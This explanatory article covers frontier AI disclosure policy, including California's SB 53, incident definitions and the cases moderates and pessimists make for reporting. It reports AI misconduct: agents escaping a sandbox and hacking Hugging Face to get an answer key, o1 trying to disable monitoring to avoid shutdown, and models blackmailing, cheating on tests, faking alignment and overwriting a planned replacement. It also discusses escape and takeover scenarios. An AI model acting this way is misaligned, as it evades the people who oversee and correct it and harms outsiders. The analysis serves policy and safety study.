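# Frontier AI transparency and incident reporting: why pessimists and moderates both ask for them

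## What are people asking AI companies to disclose, and who is asking?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the limit of current capability, and only a handful of companies build them. Their staff train and test each new model and use it in the company's own research weeks or months before the public gets access, if it ever does, so the companies learn what the model can do and how it fails well before anyone else. Researchers, campaigners, legislators and some people inside the companies have asked governments to narrow this gap in knowledge. They want the companies to publish their safety practices, report serious incidents to the authorities and leave staff free to speak up. California passed a law in 2025 that includes a version of these requests.

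### The knowledge gap

The gap between a company's first internal use of a model, including testing, and its public release varies a good deal. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its public launch, according to Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. They think the gap has since shortened, though outsiders often cannot tell by how much. Anthropic staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, from 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced it on 7 April, gave it to a small set of cybersecurity partners and at that point planned no general release. Internal use also differs from public use because employees may work with versions that lack the usual safety filters, and the model may have access to the code and computers that will train its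 successor.

Some models stay internal for much longer. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Acharya and Delaney) describes an OpenAI model that performed at gold-medal level on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, and that OpenAI would hold back for months after it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources, reported that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones. By late 2026, staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to widen. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), he argues that preparing a model for the public takes work that a company could spend on building the next one, and that the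 commercial reward for that work is shrinking.

Outside evaluators do get access to models before release, usually for a short time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks on GPT-5, and the biosecurity group SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, according to miclchen's tally in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Models that never leave the company may get no outside evaluation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists as an evidence gap that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop, safeguard and evaluate most advanced models, and least about those used internally. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, add that regulators need to know which internal systems exist before they can oversee them, but cannot compel companies to hand over that information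 without oversight.

Developers don't always know what their own systems have done. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) running on experimental OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI's own account is that it learned of the break-in from Hugging Face days later. Companies can only disclose what they have noticed, so people who ask for disclosure are partly asking companies to look harder for such incidents.

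### The three requests

The AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* reports that in June 2025 a working group convened by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections as near-term priorities for governing AI. Most such requests amount to these three measures.

Transparency means publishing safety practices and model assessments, usually in two documents. A safety framework describes how a company assesses and limits catastrophic risk across its models. Google's, for instance, defines "critical capability levels", points past which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. A transparency report covers a single model and describes its uses, its limitations and the results of its risk assessments, often as part of a longer document that developers call a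 system card.

Companies were already producing both voluntarily, but they could be late or skip one. According to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in 2025 with no system card, and Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro that year weeks before publishing information about its safety tests. During those weeks, nobody outside Google could tell whether it had run any.

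A legal duty needs a more precise definition than "near the limit of current capability". California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. The most extensive duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) want more detail about the models that companies use on their own research, including how long a model typically works without human steering and what share of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They accept that such details could help competitors or people trying to get round the safeguards, so they propose that companies publish summaries and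 give the sensitive parts to regulators and trusted outside reviewers.

Incident reports go to government authorities rather than the public. Under SB 53, a developer that discovers a "critical safety incident" must tell California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public may learn very little even when a company fully complies.

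Protection for staff who report problems is a check on the companies' other disclosures. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that the companies "do the homework and grade the homework". An employee is often the only person in a position to notice a false assessment. One such protection, also in SB 53, is a ban on contracts that stop safety staff from taking evidence of a catastrophic danger to the state Attorney General.

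### Incidents, near misses and hazards

People in this debate mean different things by "incident", and what a company has to report can depend on which definition a legislature picks.

In 2025 an AI system accidentally deleted all of a company's code, which was clearly an incident because it caused harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. An example would be an agent that escapes its test environment and gets into a stranger's server, where an engineer cuts the connection before it changes anything. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, and it can exist before any incident or near miss. Researchers exposed one in 2025 when they showed that AI models were capable of blackmail and deception. The blackmail took place in a test and had no real victim.

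*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) sets out the stages by which a flaw in an AI system can lead to harm. The flaw itself is a hazard. Once the system interacts with the outside world, the hazard becomes a "situation", which can produce a near miss or a harm event. The paper counts near misses and harm events as incidents, and classes hazards and situations separately as "issues".

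The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, instead defines an AI incident as an event that leads to actual harm, and it classes near misses as hazards (Perset and Aranda, 2024, *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*). The escaped agent in the example above is therefore a hazard under the OECD's definitions but an incident under the other definition. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared definitions from databases and laws and found the same split across the field.

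| Definition | Actual harm | Near miss | Hazard found in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and Heim, "incident" | Yes | Yes | No, an "issue" |
| AI Incident Database, a public catalogue | Yes | Yes | No |
| OECD, "AI incident" | Yes | No, a hazard | No, a hazard |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Yes, if serious | No | No |
| SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Only with death, injury or catastrophic loss | Only certain deception of the developer | Not if the test was designed to elicit it |

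A definition that covers only incidents that caused harm keeps reports few and makes it fairly clear when a company has broken the rule. Including near misses gives earlier warning but leaves more to a company's judgement about what might have happened. OpenAI told the California Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the state's complaint. That total does not show how many of the episodes harmed an outsider, how many came close and how many never left the company's machines. Under a harm-only definition, the company would have to report only the first group.

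### Pessimists and moderates

The people asking for disclosure disagree about how dangerous AI is, and they disagree mostly about alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and a capable model can learn to get the reward by cheating. It is an open question whether engineers can fix such problems before models become much more capable than people.

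A pessimist thinks aligning very capable AI is so hard that current methods will probably fail. A moderate takes catastrophic risk seriously but thinks it is uncertain, and probably manageable with good rules and engineering. Both positions exist inside the companies. Some insiders who spoke to Mills believed the control problems were fixable, while others were unconvinced and said companies should stop training new models entirely. These views match the two positions only roughly, because halting training is a policy, and someone could think alignment is nearly hopeless on technical grounds and still doubt that a halt would hold.

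"Pessimist" and "moderate" mark regions of a spectrum. Few people call themselves either, and a person's place on the spectrum can shift after a new model or accident. Many people fall outside it because they doubt that AI poses a catastrophic risk, though some of them still want oversight. Gary Marcus, usually a sceptic about AI safety concerns, told the US Senate that independent oversight was "vital" because of the amount of money at stake.

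The people asking are a mixed group. Transformer's examples include the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, along with Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, two governance researchers who jointly described transparency as the key to making AI go well. Ball later advised the Trump White House. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors included Google DeepMind staff, proposed that developers report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society.

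Three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, pushed for SB 53 in California, and the state Legislature recorded them as the bill's sources. Anthropic endorsed the final bill and said it largely matched what the company already did. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, OpenAI and Google did not oppose the bill but stressed that they wanted federal law to prevent a patchwork of state rules.

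### Timeline

The law firm Goodwin explains in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that California's first attempt, SB 1047, was stricter than SB 53.

- **September 2024:** Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047 after the legislature passes it.
- **June 2025:** Newsom's working group publishes *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).
- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53.
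- **1 January 2026:** SB 53 takes effect.
- **July 2026:** Agents running on experimental OpenAI models break into Hugging Face.
- **November 2026:** California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sues OpenAI over that attack and others.

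## Why do moderates want this information?

Moderates think AI could cause a catastrophe, but they don't know how likely that is or which rules would prevent it. In 2025 a panel of 96 experts led by Yoshua Bengio called this an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early, on little evidence, may impose useless or unnecessary rules, but one that waits for better evidence may be unprepared, or too late to do anything, if AI capabilities jump.

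*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* summarizes the panel's findings: the evidence was already clear for some harms, such as scams and privacy violations, but only partial for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. From that partial evidence, some experts concluded that these harms were decades away, while others thought society-wide harm could come within months. A legislature can base a fraud law on records of fraud, but in 2025 it would have had to base a law against loss of control mostly on forecasts.

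Moderates want to start with rules that mainly produce evidence, then set stricter rules based on what that evidence shows. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, explain why the first kind of rule needs less justification. They distinguish "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from "process" regulation, which limits how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process. Uncertainty about whether an ingredient is harmful may be a good reason to delay a ban, but it is also a reason to require the label sooner. The same reasoning applies to safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protections.

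In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) go further and suggest that reducing uncertainty and disagreement is arguably the main task of frontier AI regulation for now. This argument holds only if some possible finding would change what the government does next, because otherwise the evidence is not worth the effort of collecting.

### What the California working group recommended

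When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he said California's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". He asked three people to lead a study: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Chayes, dean of computing at UC Berkeley. Their group published a draft report in March 2025, received more than 60 comments and finished in June. The report took no position on any particular bill.

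Most importantly, the group widened what counts as evidence. Some members of Congress had opposed SB 1047 on the grounds that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. The group argued that policymakers can also use historical comparisons, simulations and adversarial tests, and that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm. In one such test, OpenAI's o1 model tried to switch off a monitoring mechanism in 5% of cases when testers made it appear that they would shut the model down for acting on its goal. The group thought that such results probably showed no immediate risk, but did show how hard it could become to evaluate models and keep control of them.

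The group called its approach "trust but verify". Developers know the most about their own models, so the government trusts them to design and publish safety practices. Outsiders then check the developers' claims. The group thought disclosure was necessary for this but not sufficient.

The group's case for transparency relied on a 2024 index that scored 14 developers on how much they disclosed. The developers averaged 47% for information about risks, 31% for what they did to reduce those risks and 15% for the effects of their models once in use. The group wanted companies to disclose more about their training data, safety and security practices, testing before release, and how people use the released models. It often preferred disclosure to the public over disclosure to regulators alone, because journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are often the first to notice a harm. It answered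 the objection about trade secrets by arguing that a company loses little by publishing what its competitors already know.

Third-party assessment was the main way to verify. Thousands of outside researchers, far more than any company employs, are willing to look for flaws, and they have no commercial ties to the developer. But many companies' terms of service forbid testing that finds flaws, and a researcher who breaks them risks a ban or a lawsuit. The group favoured a safe harbour, which would legally protect people who test models in good faith.

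Whistleblowers could disclose information that companies would withhold. Existing protections mostly cover reports of lawbreaking, but a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not have broken any law. The group therefore suggested that legislators consider protecting good-faith reports about a wider range of risks.

The group proposed requiring developers to report incidents after release, which it called adverse events, and letting users report them voluntarily. It advised starting with a narrow, clearly defined list of harms and expanding it as reports came in, because overly broad reporting systems have made useful reports hard to find among trivial ones. It also warned that people often fail to report even when the law requires it, as has happened with vaccine reactions.

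The group advised matching thresholds, the cut-offs that decide which companies a rule covers, to the rule's purpose. A rule meant to spare start-ups could use company size, and a rule against misuse could use the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. A threshold based on training computation is practical because a developer can estimate the amount before training begins and outsiders may be able to check it. But it predicts risk poorly, partly because newer models gain much of their ability from extra computation when they answer a question. The group would use training computation only as a first filter.

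### Tobacco, oil and the internet

The group drew much of its case from history. By the 1950s, studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm. The companies publicly stressed uncertainty and fought a proposal in South Dakota to put a skull and crossbones on cigarette packs. The 1966 federal warning was a single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Litigation eventually forced the companies to disclose what they knew, and the 1998 settlement cost them an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

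The oil industry had a similar history. In 1968 a report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. In 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down the risk. The group concluded that independent assessment could have given policymakers the evidence they needed to limit the damage. The case also supported the group's broader view of evidence, because the industry's forecasts were informative long before most of the warming they predicted had occurred.

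Engineers designed the early internet for a small community of people who trusted each other. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that he meant only to count connected machines, but it compromised 5–10% of them within a day. The weaknesses remained after the incident because by then the design was hard to change. The group took this as a warning that the chance to build in safety does not last.

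These cases support disclosure less firmly than the group suggests. The link between smoking and cancer was public by 1964, when the US Surgeon General reported on it, but the rules stayed weak long afterwards. Researchers had described the internet's security problems years before Morris exposed them. Concealment made things worse in tobacco and oil, but in all three cases governments did too little with the good evidence people had. The group itself concluded from the tobacco case that transparency was not enough and that someone independent had to check companies' claims.

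Some commenters on the draft thought the comparison was unfair because AI companies already publish safety reports and invite outside testing. The group wrote that it did not mean to suggest AI companies had the same motives. It also gave examples of regulation that worked without holding back an industry, such as seat belts, which the United States required in new cars from 1968. Car makers opposed the requirement, but it did not make American manufacturers less competitive.

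### Anthropic's proposal

Three weeks after the group finished, Anthropic published its own transparency proposal, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), for use at state, federal or international level. The rules would cover only the largest developers, with suggested cut-offs of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research or capital. Each developer would publish a framework for assessing and reducing certain risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear harms and harms from misaligned models acting on their own. It would also publish a system card with each new model and certify that it was following its framework. Lying about compliance would become illegal, so existing whistleblower protections would apply.

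Anthropic, making the moderates' case, said that views differ on whether and when AI could pose catastrophic risks, and that disclosure could help policymakers decide whether "further regulation is warranted". It opposed rigid government standards because methods for evaluating models go out of date within months.

Anthropic had an interest in the outcome. It acknowledged that its proposed framework was "akin to" its own existing policy, so the law would have required it to change little. The law would also have stopped rivals from abandoning voluntary disclosures, and let each company decide how much risk was acceptable. None of this makes the reasoning wrong, and the ban on false statements would have bound Anthropic too. But the core terms required no incident reports and no outside checks on a company's certificate, so they offered much less verification than the California group wanted.

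### After a year of SB 53

*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) presented SB 53 as a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence. Both writers contributed to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a longer Carnegie Endowment report published in November 2026. It keeps the California group's argument, but says that risks that used to be hypothetical are now documented, since models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

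They still see an evidence dilemma, because AI changes so quickly that an early rule may lock in the wrong policy. But they say SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They think California needs to find better ways to evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

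Much of that list concerns verification, which critics had singled out early. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, pointed out that the law holds companies to their own commitments but provides no systematic way to check them, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

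Three people who worked on the Carnegie report have since changed jobs. Cuéllar, who also co-led the California group, went to Anthropic. Dean Ball, one of the report's advisers, went to OpenAI. Michael Chen joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. The report discloses these moves and says that all three did their work on it beforehand. The moves are not evidence that the analysis is biased, but they do suggest that few people know how to check AI companies and that the companies hire from that group, which makes it harder to keep the independence that "trust but verify" relies on.

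### Does asking for evidence favour delay?

Casper and colleagues argue that a high standard of evidence systematically hides some risks. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and Microsoft patched the problems without publishing a report on the incident. Researchers also learn more about harms that are easy to measure or have already happened, so a demand for past evidence is most likely to miss a catastrophe with no precedent. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that record contributed to engineers neglecting the warnings.

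They add that industries have used such demands to delay action. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, said after he split with the company that demanding scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues' recent example is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), which called for a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policy. By their count, five of its seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies, including Li, who co-led the California study. According to a later note on the statement, several authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note did not name them.

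Moderates reply that disclosure rules don't have to wait. The California group wanted transparency measures even where the link between AI and a particular outcome was not yet certain. Casper and colleagues agree, and list 15 process rules that governments could adopt at once, including frontier model registration, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. In February 2025 they found that the United States had fully adopted only one of the 15, a government institute for AI safety.

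This reply answers the objection for disclosure but not for safety standards. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. If nobody says how much understanding is enough, a government could keep collecting evidence indefinitely.

### Which findings would change the rules?

Some findings would clearly favour stricter rules. An outside tester might find a dangerous capability that the developer's own assessment had missed, or serious incidents might happen at companies that had followed their published frameworks, which would mean the frameworks were too weak. The case for looser rules would grow if outside testers kept confirming what developers said, or if capabilities that looked dangerous in the laboratory made little difference outside it. A low number of incident reports is harder to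 interpret, because a company that has no incidents and a company that doesn't look for them will both report none.

Bommasani and colleagues proposed that researchers and policymakers draw up a blueprint in advance, matching possible conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. People who disagreed about how likely a condition was could still agree on what to do if it arose. Casper and colleagues called the milestones for this work "unworkably vague", since nobody could tell when they had been met. The California group recommended a concrete plan for basing decisions on disclosed information but did not supply one. Anthropic did not say which findings would warrant further regulation.

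Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that researchers still dispute which properties of a model are dangerous and how to measure them, so a legislature would struggle to write those properties into a law. They want disclosure partly to help people recognise such properties when they appear.

AI companies have nonetheless written conditions of this kind for themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls them "if-then commitments". For example, if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use biological or chemical weapons, the developer adds security measures, limits on release and real-time monitoring. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of the idea, argued that such commitments let people prepare without agreeing on whether the danger is close, and could serve as prototypes for regulation.

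Companies' safety policies have weaknesses as prototypes. They govern a company's own safeguards and don't specify when a government should act. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) found that companies sort their triggers by type of hazard and have none for cases that fall between the types, such as a model that copies itself out of the company but fails to improve itself further. Companies can also change their triggers. Reacting to one such change, METR's policy director worried that abandoning "binary thresholds" would let risk rise gradually with no clear point at which to stop.

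California has since moved towards stricter rules. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Newsom told state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors based inside companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting. In November the state proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for AI laboratories (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). This is roughly the order moderates had in mind, with disclosure first and stricter rules afterwards. But without prior agreement on what evidence would justify stricter rules, a company that opposes them can say the evidence still falls short, and a critic can say it was sufficient a year earlier. In mid-November, by Moses's account, frontier models still did not have to meet any safety standard before release.

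## Why do pessimists want it, if they already expect disaster?

Moderates want disclosure because they haven't decided what the rules should be, but many pessimists decided long ago. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. Incident reports are unlikely to make its staff more worried, yet MIRI has supported federal reporting rules since 2024. The AI Futures Project, a research group that also expects the current AI race to end badly, wants companies to publish nearly all their research.

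Pessimists want the information because they hope visible failures will persuade people who are still waiting for evidence, and because they want governments to know enough about AI companies to be able to stop them.

### The warning-shot argument

A warning shot is a visible AI failure, short of catastrophe, that shows a larger danger in time to act. Some writers set the bar much higher. One definition, quoted by the research project AI Impacts, requires a global catastrophe that lowers the risk of human extinction by making people more concerned. Reporting laws could bring much smaller events to light, and the argument for them as a source of warnings has four premises:

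1. Dangerous failures will appear in small forms before a catastrophe.
2. Developers will see them before anyone else does.
3. Mandatory reporting will put them before policymakers in a form they understand.
4. Policymakers will then act.

All four have serious critics, and many of the critics are themselves pessimists.

### Will small failures come first?

Early writing on AI safety often assumed that AI would seem fine until shortly before people lost control of it, according to *Preparing for a Warning Shot*, a 2026 forum post. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI still hold a version of this view. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that "superintelligences don't give warning shots", because a system able to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first. They also don't expect danger to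 grow in proportion to ability, so an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet.

Rapid progress could also leave too little time to act on a warning. If AI systems take over AI research, they might produce substantially superhuman successors within months or a few years. A legislature that learned of an alarming failure at the start of that period could still be debating its response at the end.

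*Preparing for a Warning Shot* gives three reasons to expect failures before a disaster. A model that expects its developers to change its values before it is strong enough to take over might act early and fail. Current models are very good at some things and poor at others, so one might overestimate itself and get caught. Progress may also turn out slower than the early arguments assumed. Answering the forum question *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?*, one writer expected AI employees to embezzle money, AI assistants to threaten their users and AI soldiers to desert.

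The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face gives these replies some support. A model used previously unknown software flaws to escape its test environment, then hacked another company in search of an answer key. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, said the break-in combined abilities people had previously seen only separately. He expects systems with longer-term goals to fail far more ambitiously. But a model pursuing a test score has no reason to wait, so the break-in is weak evidence about whether a model with a long-term plan would reveal itself early.

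### Will developers notice them?

A capable model might hide its failures by behaving well whenever it suspected a test. Its developer would then have nothing to report, even though SB 53 covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

Developers also lack a reliable way to find out everything a model can do. In a May 2024 letter to Senator Mitt Romney's office, MIRI (2024) wrote that testing for misuse is already hard, because testers must work out what a person could achieve with the model's help. Testing for risks from the model's own behaviour is harder, because testers must work out its full range of abilities, and nobody knows how to measure success at that.

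Pessimists want reporting because models will probably be bad at concealment before they are good at it. Testers have already caught models cheating on coding problems and pretending to share their developers' aims, and in one case caught a model trying to overwrite its planned replacement. A company that looks hard for such behavior during this period could learn a lot, but a reporting duty alone doesn't make it look. MIRI's letter went beyond reporting and asked for external audits and for tests from the training stage onward.

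### Will officials understand the reports?

A company that notices and reports a failure can still describe it as a bug, and may sincerely believe that it was one. Yudkowsky and Soares think this has happened repeatedly. When AI models have tried to escape in laboratory tests, for example, people could reasonably say that it happened only occasionally, that the settings were contrived, or that the models were perhaps only playing a role, since each excuse is reasonable taken alone.

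After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the probable cause to a silver-plated copper wire with worn insulation, near a coolant line prone to leaks, because they understood every component. But when an AI model misbehaves, its developer typically retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it. An incident report may therefore describe the symptom accurately but give an official no way to judge whether the cause is trivial.

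*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) warns that uncertainty over what counts as losing control of an AI system could make early warning shots hard to identify. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argues in *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* that most candidate events will look like a "confused mess". She argues that a warning shot works only on someone who already knows that such an event would confirm the danger and can quickly recognise it.

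It can also be hard to establish that AI caused the harm. In August 2026, *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, examined several possible disasters. A pandemic engineered with AI's help would be shocking enough to serve as a warning, but investigators might never connect it to AI, just as scientists still dispute where COVID-19 came from. An attacker could spread the work over several accounts and models, and the AI company might not have kept the conversations or might prefer to conceal them.

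The case for mandatory reporting is strongest here, because the developer often holds the only records that could settle the matter. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its coding agent to run most of a cyber operation autonomously. MIRI's team treats that disclosure as luck. A legal duty to report would make such disclosures depend less on a company's goodwill, provided that the law's definition of an incident covered them. SB 53's definition mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic loss. Regular reports could also help with Elmore's problem by teaching officials what to look for, though officials who see many reports may stop being alarmed.

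### Will officials act?

MIRI's team calls it "frog boiling" when people adjust to each small change and never experience a moment that demands a response. Police use of drones to deliver tear gas, in 2018 and again in 2024, caused regional outrage but no lasting response. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same with AI escape attempts, with each a little more competent than the last and none making news until one succeeds.

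Even a sudden disaster may produce the wrong response. The MIRI team puts the extra deaths from COVID-19 at 15 to 35 million, yet governments have done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the world did not ban the riskiest virus research, though many experts thought a laboratory leak might have started the pandemic. After an AI-assisted attack, a government might decide that it needs more AI for defence. Anthropic made roughly that argument when it disclosed the 2025 operation, saying that the abilities that made its model useful to attackers also made it crucial to defenders.

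*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to model two players racing to build very powerful AI. Each compares its payoff from leading, L, with its payoff from following, F. A disaster would do everyone the same harm, D, whoever caused it, so D cancels out at the point where a player is indifferent between leading and following (L = F). A warning shot that makes both players raise their estimate of D therefore leaves the pressure to race almost unchanged. If each player also thinks its own AI is more likely to be safe than its rival's, a higher D gives it more reason to get there first, so the warning speeds up the race. In this model, a warning helps only if it leads governments to change the payoffs, for instance by making developers liable for harm or requiring the winner to share its gains.

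The result assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, which may not be true for real companies. It also doesn't rule out the pessimists' own reply that governments act on shocks when somebody has a plan ready. Yudkowsky and Soares's example is the US invasion of Iraq after the September 11 attacks. Iraq was largely unconnected to the attacks, but some officials already wanted to topple its government, and the attacks gave them an opening. A more recent case is California, which moved toward stricter rules in the months after the Hugging Face break-in, although officials there had also been working on AI rules for years.

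### Can anyone rely on a warning shot?

MIRI's team turned these doubts into eight criteria. A warning shot has to be likely, early enough, visceral, sudden and unexpected. People have to blame AI for it and direct their anger at continued AI development, and a workable policy has to be available when it happens. None of the cases the team examined, which included pandemics, military uses of AI and cyberattacks on infrastructure, clearly met the criteria. An attack on the power grid or water supply would be visceral, for example, but people have expected one for years, and in a conflict they would be angry at the enemy country. The team concluded that there may never be a warning shot that produces an adequate response, and that nobody should wait for one.

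The team did not examine an AI system acting on its own, leaving that case for future work. This is a large gap for reporting laws, because that is when a developer's reports matter most and blame is easiest to assign.

All four premises also have to be true. If each had a 70% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the whole argument would have about a 24% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). These figures are only illustrative, but they show why a pessimist can doubt warning shots and still support reporting. Someone who thinks the current course probably ends in extinction would gladly take a one-in-four chance of changing it, especially through a law that costs companies little. But it would be foolish to rely on that chance, as Yudkowsky and Soares and the MIRI team both say.

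### What MIRI would use the information for

MIRI's own requests are more about preparation than persuasion. In 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring quarterly reports from developers of the most powerful models and owners of the largest computing clusters. MIRI (2024) supported the rule, writing that the information could help the government prepare for rapid advances and "prevent or halt dangerous AI development".

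MIRI suggested that a company that decided mid-quarter to start a large unplanned training run should report it promptly, for example within a week, so that it could not time risky runs to fall just after a quarterly report. It said the government should ask how companies use AI to speed up their own research, what they forecast about future models, and what security incidents and near misses they have had. The government should also know where the large clusters are, which chips they contain and how much power they draw. MIRI also wanted to know who at each company could order a shutdown, on what criteria, and whether anyone had rehearsed it. It mentioned a fire at a French data centre where turning off the electricity took three hours because the site had no universal cut-off.

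MIRI expected the government to keep much of this information secret. Details of how to train more capable models would get the highest protection, test results would go to selected agencies, and only low-risk information would circulate widely. The California working group preferred public disclosure, but MIRI meant the information for officials who might one day have to intervene.

In November 2025 a member of MIRI's governance team welcomed a Senate bill on similar grounds. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) explains that developers would have to give the Department of Energy essentially all information about an advanced system before deploying it, including its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The department would then propose a permanent system of oversight to Congress within 360 days. The writer argued that the bill "creates understanding today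 so that we can take action tomorrow". But the bill would not by itself prevent superintelligence, and it required no disclosure before training or internal use, when a dangerous system could already be a threat.

### What a halt would need

MIRI wants an international halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for one, led by the United States and China. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. California's SB 53 defines frontier models as starting at 10^26 operations, a hundred times the proposed limit, so the treaty would prohibit training any new model the law covers.

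Incident reports establish that something happened, but countries observing such a ban would need confidence that nobody was breaking it, including in places their rivals had reason to hide. Scher and colleagues would have governments find existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips, because there is no reliable way to check remotely what a chip is doing. Governments would also use satellite images, electricity records, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. Inspectors might visit aluminium smelters, which use about as much power as data centres, to check that nobody had secretly converted them.

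Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this does not exist, and sketch a staged path towards it. The early stages would mostly involve transparency: before any limits applied, the two countries would share information about AI developments, publish some of it to highlight emerging risks, and later notify each other of major training runs. A state reporting law could contribute some trained officials and habits of disclosure, but almost none of the verification.

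### AI 2040 and total research transparency

Kokotajlo thinks loss of control is more likely than not if the present race continues, but the AI Futures Project would use information to steer AI development rather than to end it. Its 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, recommends what the group calls Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to slow down and superintelligence arrives around 2040 instead of 2030. Kokotajlo has also worked with Dean Ball on a narrower transparency proposal.

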